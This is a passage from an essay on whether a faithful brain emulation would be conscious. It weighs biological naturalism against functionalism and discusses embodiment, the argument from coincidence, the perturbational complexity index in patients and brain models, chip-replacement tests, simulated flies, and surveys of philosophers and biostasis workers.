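Block himself suspects that consciousness might need a particular kind of mechanism. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he distinguished a role, which is an abstract pattern of what causes what, from its realizer, the mechanism that carries it out. For example, an electronic circuit and a set of gears can both play the role of adding numbers. Block doesn't think the material itself matters, so neurons that used different ions might support consciousness just as well if they worked in a similar way.

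One candidate he has suggested is the way brains process information, because the only systems we are sure are conscious do so mainly by converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back. In a 2022 post that Pelczar quotes, he wrote, "We would be foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant." But Godfrey-Smith points out that this may just be a good way to build a brain. Direct electrical connections are fast but might be hard to modify through learning, and chemicals that spread everywhere are slow and imprecise. Evolution would then have favoured the combination whether or not it had anything to do with experience. Block told Carroll that he considers a biological requirement as plausible as the alternative, but has no really strong evidence for it.

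Other biological naturalists keep the idea that the brain computes and change what "compute" means. Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, summarises a view that he developed with Jaan Aru. Biological computation, they argue, has three features:

- It mixes discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry.
- Its levels are inseparable, so changing the physical details changes the computation.
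- Limits on energy shape how it works at every level.

This resembles McLean's objection that the brain has no separate software to copy. Milinkovic and Aru don't restrict consciousness to carbon-based life, but they think an artificial mind may need a new kind of physical system.

Scientists could test the claim about levels. Seth describes measures of whether a higher level is "closed", meaning that information about the lower levels wouldn't improve predictions about the higher one. If knowing the state of every ion channel greatly improved predictions of a network's activity, a model without ion channels would be missing something. But this would show only that the copy needs more detail, and detail that affects only movement would give the same result. The blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) discusses the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why the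 claim should be true of consciousness when it isn't true of other things the body does, such as motor control. Milinkovic's summary includes no experiment that answers that question.

### What could the copy include?

An ordinary computer could calculate the effects of most of these properties without having the properties themselves.

| Proposed requirement | The copy on an ordinary computer | Artificial hardware that might have it |
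|---|---|---|
| Searle's causal powers | Could not get them just by running a program | Unknown, because Searle did not identify them |
| Prediction that keeps the system alive | Would make the predictions, but would not depend on them to survive | A machine that rebuilds itself |
| Metabolism | Would calculate the chemical changes | Synthetic cells, perhaps with another chemistry |
| Large-scale rhythms | Would calculate them and their effects on firing | Circuits with parts like cell membranes |
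| The brain's electromagnetic field | Would calculate it, while the chips produced a different field | A device that produces a field like the brain's |
| Electrical and chemical signalling | Would represent both | A device that converts signals back and forth |
| Biological computation | Would approximate its continuous changes | A physical system whose levels interact as a brain's do |

Functionalists reply that calculating the effects is enough. If a shortage of glucose makes a neuron fire less, the program can store a glucose level and reduce the simulated neuron's firing when that level drops. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* argues that simulated body regulation differs physically from real regulation, but that this difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary for consciousness. Block answers that a computer can carry out all the computations involved in freezing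 without anything freezing, much as Searle argued about storms. But Block thinks nobody knows whether consciousness is like freezing in this way.

A functionalist can also ask what evidence would show that consciousness requires a particular biological property. If replacing that property left a person's behaviour unchanged, as with Chalmers's chips, their reports couldn't show whether their experience had faded. If the property does affect what people say, the copy can include that effect. This makes it hard to justify confidence in any one biological requirement, though it doesn't prove that biology is irrelevant.

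Godfrey-Smith tries to avoid this problem by denying that the copy could do exactly what a brain does. In his view, two systems can be functionally similar only to some degree. A replacement neuron might respond a millisecond late, for example, and such differences would add up as surgeons replaced more neurons. Chalmers's gradual replacement would then change the person's behaviour in small ways, and perhaps also their experience, "First a little, then a lot".

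Chalmers answers that a substitute neuron only has to stay within the range of a living neuron's noise. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change through use, so comparing single responses misses effects that build up over time. He is right that a builder would have to copy these changes. But brains differ between people, and change within a year, by far more than a few milliseconds in timing, without any loss of consciousness. To show that experience would disappear, Godfrey-Smith would need to identify a difference that matters much more than these ordinary differences.

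### Does the copy need a body?

Some theorists think a brain, living or not, can be conscious only as part of a body that senses and acts in a world. The copy would need some kind of body to behave at all, but whether it would need one to have experiences is a separate question.

Dreams show that vivid experience doesn't require much current contact with the world. In the stage of sleep when people dream most vividly, the brain blocks most of their movements and they take in little from their senses, yet they may see a street, hear voices and feel afraid. Past contact seems to matter more, since people who have been blind from birth usually describe dreams full of sounds and touch but without pictures.

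Consciousness doesn't require movement either. Some people with damage to the brainstem can't move anything except their eyes, but they can still answer questions by blinking or looking up, and some have dictated whole books this way. Many of them can still feel their bodies, however, so their cases are weak evidence about whether someone who lost that feeling too would still be conscious.

An injury high in the spinal cord can remove most feeling and movement below the neck, but people with such injuries are plainly conscious. If emotions are experiences of the state of the body, we might expect theirs to be weaker. In 1966, the psychologist George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries and found that many felt less anger and fear than before, especially those with higher injuries. Later studies mostly found little or no loss. Even after a complete cut through the spinal cord, some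 signals from the body still reach the brain, because the vagus nerve carries information from the heart and gut without passing through the cord, and hormones travel in the blood.

So all these people still have bodies. Their brains help to control breathing or blood pressure, and developed over years of moving, touching and eating. Their cases are strong evidence that a being can be conscious without being able to move or feel its limbs, but they don't show that a brain that had never had a body could be conscious. The case for consciousness is stronger for a copy of an adult, because the scan would include whatever lasting changes a lifetime in a body had made to the brain.

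Whether a simulated body would be enough depends on why a body matters. If the brain needs a body as a source of signals, a good simulation can send the same signals. The copy could feel hungry when its simulated blood sugar fell, and feel better after a simulated meal. Seth agrees that virtual bodies should be enough if computation is enough for consciousness. But if consciousness requires a real struggle to survive, the simulated meal would not meet a real need, because the programmer could have prevented the hunger by changing a number. A robot that had to find power and avoid damage would have real needs, though Seth notes that it wouldn't rebuild itself as a cell does.

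Being alive and having a body are also separable. Scientists grow small clumps of living human brain tissue, called cerebral organoids, that usually have no body. Seth calls them an interesting test case because consciousness might be biological without requiring a body. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons isolate part of the cortex, and its sleep-like activity afterward suggests that living tissue isn't enough for consciousness.

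### Every known conscious thing is alive

The simplest argument for biological naturalism is that every uncontroversial example of a conscious being is a living animal. Seth concludes from this only that biological naturalism is no more speculative than the view that computation is enough for consciousness.

To see how much the examples support, compare how well each view predicts them. The odds on biological naturalism against functionalism, after we consider the examples, are

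odds before × P(examples | biological naturalism) / P(examples | functionalism)

If biological naturalism is true, every known conscious being will be alive, so the probability of observing this is 1. If functionalism is true, the probability is still close to 1, because nobody has yet built a machine with the functional organization of a brain. The observation therefore hardly changes the odds between the two views.

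Restricting the examples to "uncontroversial" cases weakens them further. We are sure that other people are conscious largely because they resemble us, and we are less sure about animals that resemble us less. A conscious machine would be controversial however rich its experience was, so it could not be one of the examples.

In 1900, only living things could play chess or grow leaves. Machines can now play chess but still cannot grow leaves. Predicting this would have required understanding what chess and leaves are, not just knowing that every example was alive. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to predict whether a machine could have it.

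The examples give some guidance to a builder who doesn't know which features matter. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, recommend using the human brain as a benchmark, without claiming that every conscious system must work as it does. By that standard, the copy is a much better candidate for consciousness than a program that merely talks like a person, because it shares far more with the beings we know to be conscious. A copy on hardware with real rhythms and fields like a brain's would share even more, and would meet some biological demands that an ordinary computer can't.

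## What evidence could show that a copy is conscious?

Suppose someone builds a faithful copy of a woman, and her friends question it for weeks. It remembers their holidays, laughs at the right jokes, winces when its virtual hand touches a virtual stove, and says that it is conscious. A functionalist and a biological naturalist who accepts step (3) would both predict all of this, because the copy reproduces the causes of everything the woman would have said and done. So the copy's behaviour isn't evidence for either view over the other. The same is true of any test of its internal processing that examines only processes the emulation reproduces.

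We would learn more from a failed test, but mostly about the quality of the copy. If the copy complained that everything had gone dark, the builders would look for a mistake in their model of the visual areas. Only repeated, unexplained failures would suggest that the models left out some cause that operates in living brains. Behavioural tests can therefore support or undermine step (3), but they can't decide between functionalism and rival views that accept it.

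### Are we right about ourselves only by luck?

The copy's claim to be conscious might still be evidence because of how it comes to make the claim. According to the argument from coincidence:

1. A person says "I am conscious" because of how their neurons affect one another.
2. The copy says it because its simulated neurons affect one another in the same way.
3. If the copy is wrong, this process can produce the claim in a speaker who has no experiences.
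4. People rely on the same process, so they are right only by luck.
5. It is hard to believe that we are right only by luck about something so certain, so the copy is probably right too.

Shanahan's story about Tononi's digital twin relied on a similar idea. The argument doesn't support consciousness in a program that prints "I am conscious" because someone typed the sentence into it, since that claim has a different cause from a human's. A participant in the online discussion *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* argues that if engineers copied a brain synapse by synapse, without trying to make it talk about consciousness, and it did so anyway, it would be incredible for the talk to have an entirely new cause.

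The best reply is that the copy's reports of experience could have a different cause from a person's without any coincidence. Another participant compares the copy to a kidney dialysis machine, which cleans blood without nephrons, the tiny filters that clean it in a kidney. Similarly, experience might be a biological state that causes people's reports, while something else takes its place in the copy. The reports would match because the builders made sure that the replacement had the same effects.

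Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, develops this reply to Chalmers, who had suggested that it seems lucky that the processes behind our reports come with consciousness. If experiences simply are certain carbon-based brain states, silicon creatures could still have "ersatz-experiences", Pautz's term for states that play the same roles. He compares this to a planet whose rivers contain a different liquid that people there call "water". Their beliefs about their liquid and ours about our own are both reliable, and not just by luck.

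This is a good answer to the charge of luck, but it makes it matter much less whether the copy is conscious. On the view Pautz describes, the difference between experiences and ersatz-experiences is trivial, and ours are no more valuable. If the copy's ersatz-pain is as bad as pain, we have as much reason to spare the copy from it. Someone who thinks that the copy feels nothing, and that this matters enormously, has to claim that the difference is much deeper. They can still say that experience causes our reports, but they have to accept that we are lucky to be made of the material that feels, because natural selection couldn't have favoured it over one that behaved identically.

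Believing that the copy is conscious doesn't remove all the luck in how well experiences match behaviour. Pautz imagines a world physically identical to ours in which oranges taste like rotten flesh, yet everyone eats them eagerly and says they taste great. If experience is distinct from anything physical or functional, and an extra law connects the two, that law could have produced such a mismatch. Organizational invariance wouldn't prevent this, because the copy and the original would have the same awful experience and both would praise the orange. The argument from coincidence therefore works best for functionalists who think that experience is identical to a functional state. Chalmers, who thinks an extra law is needed, still has to explain why that law matches experiences to behaviour so well.

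Some philosophers respond by doubting our own reports instead of trusting the copy's. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that scientists could not settle this by discovering exactly why people say they are conscious, because each of the main positions on the hard problem has its own explanation of these reports, and we have no way of deciding which is correct.

### A test for patients who cannot respond

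Doctors face a related difficulty with patients who survive a coma but can't speak or follow instructions. Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced a test that doesn't require the patient to do anything. It measures the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, in four steps:

1. A magnetic coil held against the head delivers a brief pulse that makes neurons in one part of the cortex fire.
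2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat this many times and average the results.
3. From the recordings, a computer estimates which places in the cortex responded and when. It puts the answers in a grid, with a row for each place, a column for each moment, and a 1 wherever the response was significant.
4. A compression algorithm, similar to those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the grid.

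The index is then

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

where c is the number of patterns and L is the number of entries in the grid. H corrects for how many of the entries are 1s, so that a response doesn't score highly just for being large. For example, if a grid has 100,000 entries and 20% are 1s, H is about 0.72. A grid that needs 1,000 patterns then scores 0.23, and one that needs 2,390 scores 0.55. A completely random grid would score close to 1.

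Casali and colleagues recorded two kinds of simple response in one volunteer during deep sleep. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse set off different responses in many areas, and the PCI was 0.51. During sleep, the same pulse set off a brief local response, and the PCI was 0.21. A much stronger pulse set off a slow wave across the brain, but the PCI rose only to 0.23 because many regions responded in much the same way.

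| State | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Deep sleep | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Midazolam, propofol or xenon anaesthesia | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| Vegetative state (awake at times, with no sign of awareness) | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state (occasional deliberate behaviour) | 0.32 to 0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (aware, but able to move little except the eyes) | 0.51 to 0.62 |

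These ranges came from a small group, with only six vegetative and two locked-in patients. One person scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking, which suggests that the index tracks experience and not just responsiveness to the outside world.

*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) tested PCI on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 separated the conscious and unconscious conditions perfectly, though the researchers had chosen it using the same data. When they applied it to new patients, 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients scored above the cutoff and were classified as conscious. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state.

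Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, used the same cutoff in Moscow, and the researchers who analysed the recordings didn't know the patients' diagnoses. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cutoff, as did 4 of 11 unresponsive patients. These four may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them. Six months later, one of the four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the team didn't know how the fourth was doing.

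The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is probably the best evidence of whether a patient who can't respond is conscious. Researchers chose its cutoff using reports from people who could answer. We can extend it to patients who can't because their brains are made of the same kinds of cells, arranged in much the same way. But PCI scores have been checked only against reports from human brains, and it is disputed whether a copy's reports would be evidence that it is conscious.

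### Simulated brains with realistic scores

Several models already respond to a simulated pulse much as people do. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (Sacha, Tesler and colleagues, 2025) divided the human cortex into 68 regions and linked them using data from brain scans. A few equations describe the average activity of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons in each region. To imitate deep sleep, the team made excitatory neurons tire more after firing. To imitate anaesthetics, they also changed how long signals last at synapses.

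They then stimulated one region near the front of the brain, in 60 runs for each condition. In simulated wakefulness, the activity spread widely and lasted. In simulated sleep and anaesthesia, only a few regions responded, mostly soon after the pulse, and the PCI was lower. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* describes a similar model in which increasing a single parameter, the tiredness of the neurons, sharply lowers the PCI.

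The match with people is incomplete. Sacha and colleagues simulated both ketamine and xenon by shortening excitatory signals, which lowered the model's score about as much as simulating propofol did. Xenon also lowers the score in people, but Sinitsyn and colleagues report that people under ketamine, like dreamers, scored above the 0.31 cutoff for consciousness. In *COALIA*, another whole-brain model, the simulated response passed through much the same regions as a human one but lasted about 250 milliseconds instead of 350.

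Modellers can also tune a simulation to give complex responses. Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics*, ran one 998-region model with two sets of parameters. The default set gave simpler responses, while the set the team had tuned gave complex, wake-like ones. Complex responses were among the features they were looking for when they tuned it. The contrast is weaker in models fitted to real patients. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* reports average complexity scores, on a different scale, of 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive ones. Scores varied much more within each group than between the group averages.

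None of this is a good reason to think that the models are conscious. Sacha's model uses about six changing quantities per region, so around 400 numbers represent the activity of the whole cortex. It can't see, remember or want anything. It lacks almost all of a brain's organization, so a functionalist has no reason to call it conscious. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living cells has no reason to either. Complex responses are a useful sign of consciousness in people, but in people they accompany a great deal that the model leaves out.

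Researchers have adapted the index to slices of cortex in a dish. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) describes how chemicals that promote wakefulness make a slice's response to an electric pulse more complex. Although the slice is living tissue, it would be rash to conclude from its higher score that it has become conscious.

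The copy would include far more than any of these models, but its PCI would add little to the case for its consciousness, because a copy that accurately reproduces the brain's electrical responses must score like the original. A sleep-like score from a copy that was supposed to be awake would be a useful sign that the builders had made a mistake. Someone who thinks hardware matters would want to disturb the computer's processors instead of the simulated cortex, but there would be no way to choose a cutoff, because nobody has a group of processors already known to be conscious or unconscious.

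### Replacing part of a living brain

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test on someone we already know is conscious. Surgeons would replace a part of the person's brain that supports consciousness with a chip, then ask whether anything had changed. If the person reported losing some of their experience, and no improvement to the chip restored it, this would suggest that chips of that kind can't support consciousness. If they reported no change, the chip would seem to be an adequate substitute.

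A chip that sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the missing neurons would have sent guarantees that the person's reports stay the same, so those reports can't show whether the person's experience has changed. A participant in the online discussion wrote that such a person "will say that tomatoes are red, whatever it sees!" Chalmers saw no point in performing his own switching experiment for the same reason.

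An imperfect chip could change what a patient reports, but the fault in its signals would explain the change. Suppose a patient with a chip in the visual cortex says that colours look washed out. The engineers find that the chip responds too weakly to colour and correct it, and the patient says that the colours are back. This shows that the chip now does the job of the neurons it replaced, but not whether it produces experience or only the signals that make the patient talk about it.

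Having the operation yourself wouldn't show whether a copy is conscious because, like Joe in Chalmers's thought experiment, you would believe that nothing had changed even if your experience had faded. Reconnecting the living tissue and asking what you remember wouldn't show it either. Whether or not you had been conscious, you would remember a normal afternoon if the surgeons had updated the tissue to match what had happened, and you would have a gap in your memory if they hadn't.

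The test could still provide important evidence about premise (2) and about how much detail a copy needs. If engineers reproduced every signal they knew about and patients kept reporting the same loss, neurons would probably be influencing each other in some way that nobody had discovered. Once the engineers included that influence, however, the reports would return to normal, and the question about experience would be as open as before.

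### Are the simulated flies conscious?

A Reddit user worried that people were torturing the virtual flies in the computer-game videos. Mineault replied that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He also denied that anyone had uploaded a fly.

The information missing from the wiring diagram is an excellent reason to deny that anyone has uploaded a fly, but his conclusion about consciousness doesn't follow directly from it, because a model can be a poor copy of a fly and still be conscious. The lack of a full loop from sensation to movement isn't decisive either, since people have conscious experiences in dreams without one.

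His conclusion is still very probably right, because the main theories support it for different reasons. A biological naturalist will say that these models aren't alive. According to integrated information theory, the ordinary computers that run them have the wrong causal structure. A functionalist can point out that Shiu's model leaves out much of a fly brain's organization. Anyone who thinks the model suffers would need a theory on which very simple processing is enough for suffering, and would then have to worry that a great deal of other software suffers too.

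A faithful emulation of a fly would be a harder case than one of a human. A fly never says that it is conscious, so we couldn't apply the argument from coincidence, which starts from such a report. Flies also can't confirm when they were conscious, so nobody could set a cutoff for a fly version of PCI. We would first have to decide whether living flies have experiences, and then whether the emulation shared whatever gives them experiences.

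### What people believe

The 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers included a question on whether "mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)" would be survival or death. Just over half of those who answered this question chose death, and just over a quarter chose survival.

This question is about personal identity, so the answers are a poor guide to what philosophers think about consciousness. Someone may choose "death" because they think the emulation would feel nothing, or because they think it would be a new conscious person with the dead one's memories. Philosophers disagree about survival even when the duplicate is made of flesh. When the survey asked about a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds such a duplicate elsewhere, 40.1% called the process death and 35.2% called it survival, according to McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner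 forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*.

McKenzie and colleagues ran their own survey of people who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them later. They invited 46 people and 22 replied. In one question, they asked what respondents thought of "whole brain emulation as a revival option for yourself", and told them to imagine that it was done optimally, on brain-like hardware if necessary.

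| Would it be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 |
| Lean towards yes | 3 |
| Unsure | 1 |
| Lean towards no | 1 |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 |

This question is closer to step (6), because continuity of experience requires the emulation to have experiences. But the answer also depends on whether those experiences would be the same person's, so a "no" could mean either that the emulation would be unconscious or that it would be someone else. Because the question allows for brain-like hardware, a "yes" doesn't imply that ordinary computers would be enough. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people who choose to work in biostasis are likely to be optimistic about it.

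A larger and more representative survey would tell us more about what people believe, but not whether they are right. None of the respondents has examined a copy, and examining one wouldn't give them a new way to test whether it was conscious. One of the 22 pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of a doubter would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on. If someone copied all 22 and surveyed the copies, their answers should therefore be divided in much the same way, whether or not any of the copies was conscious.
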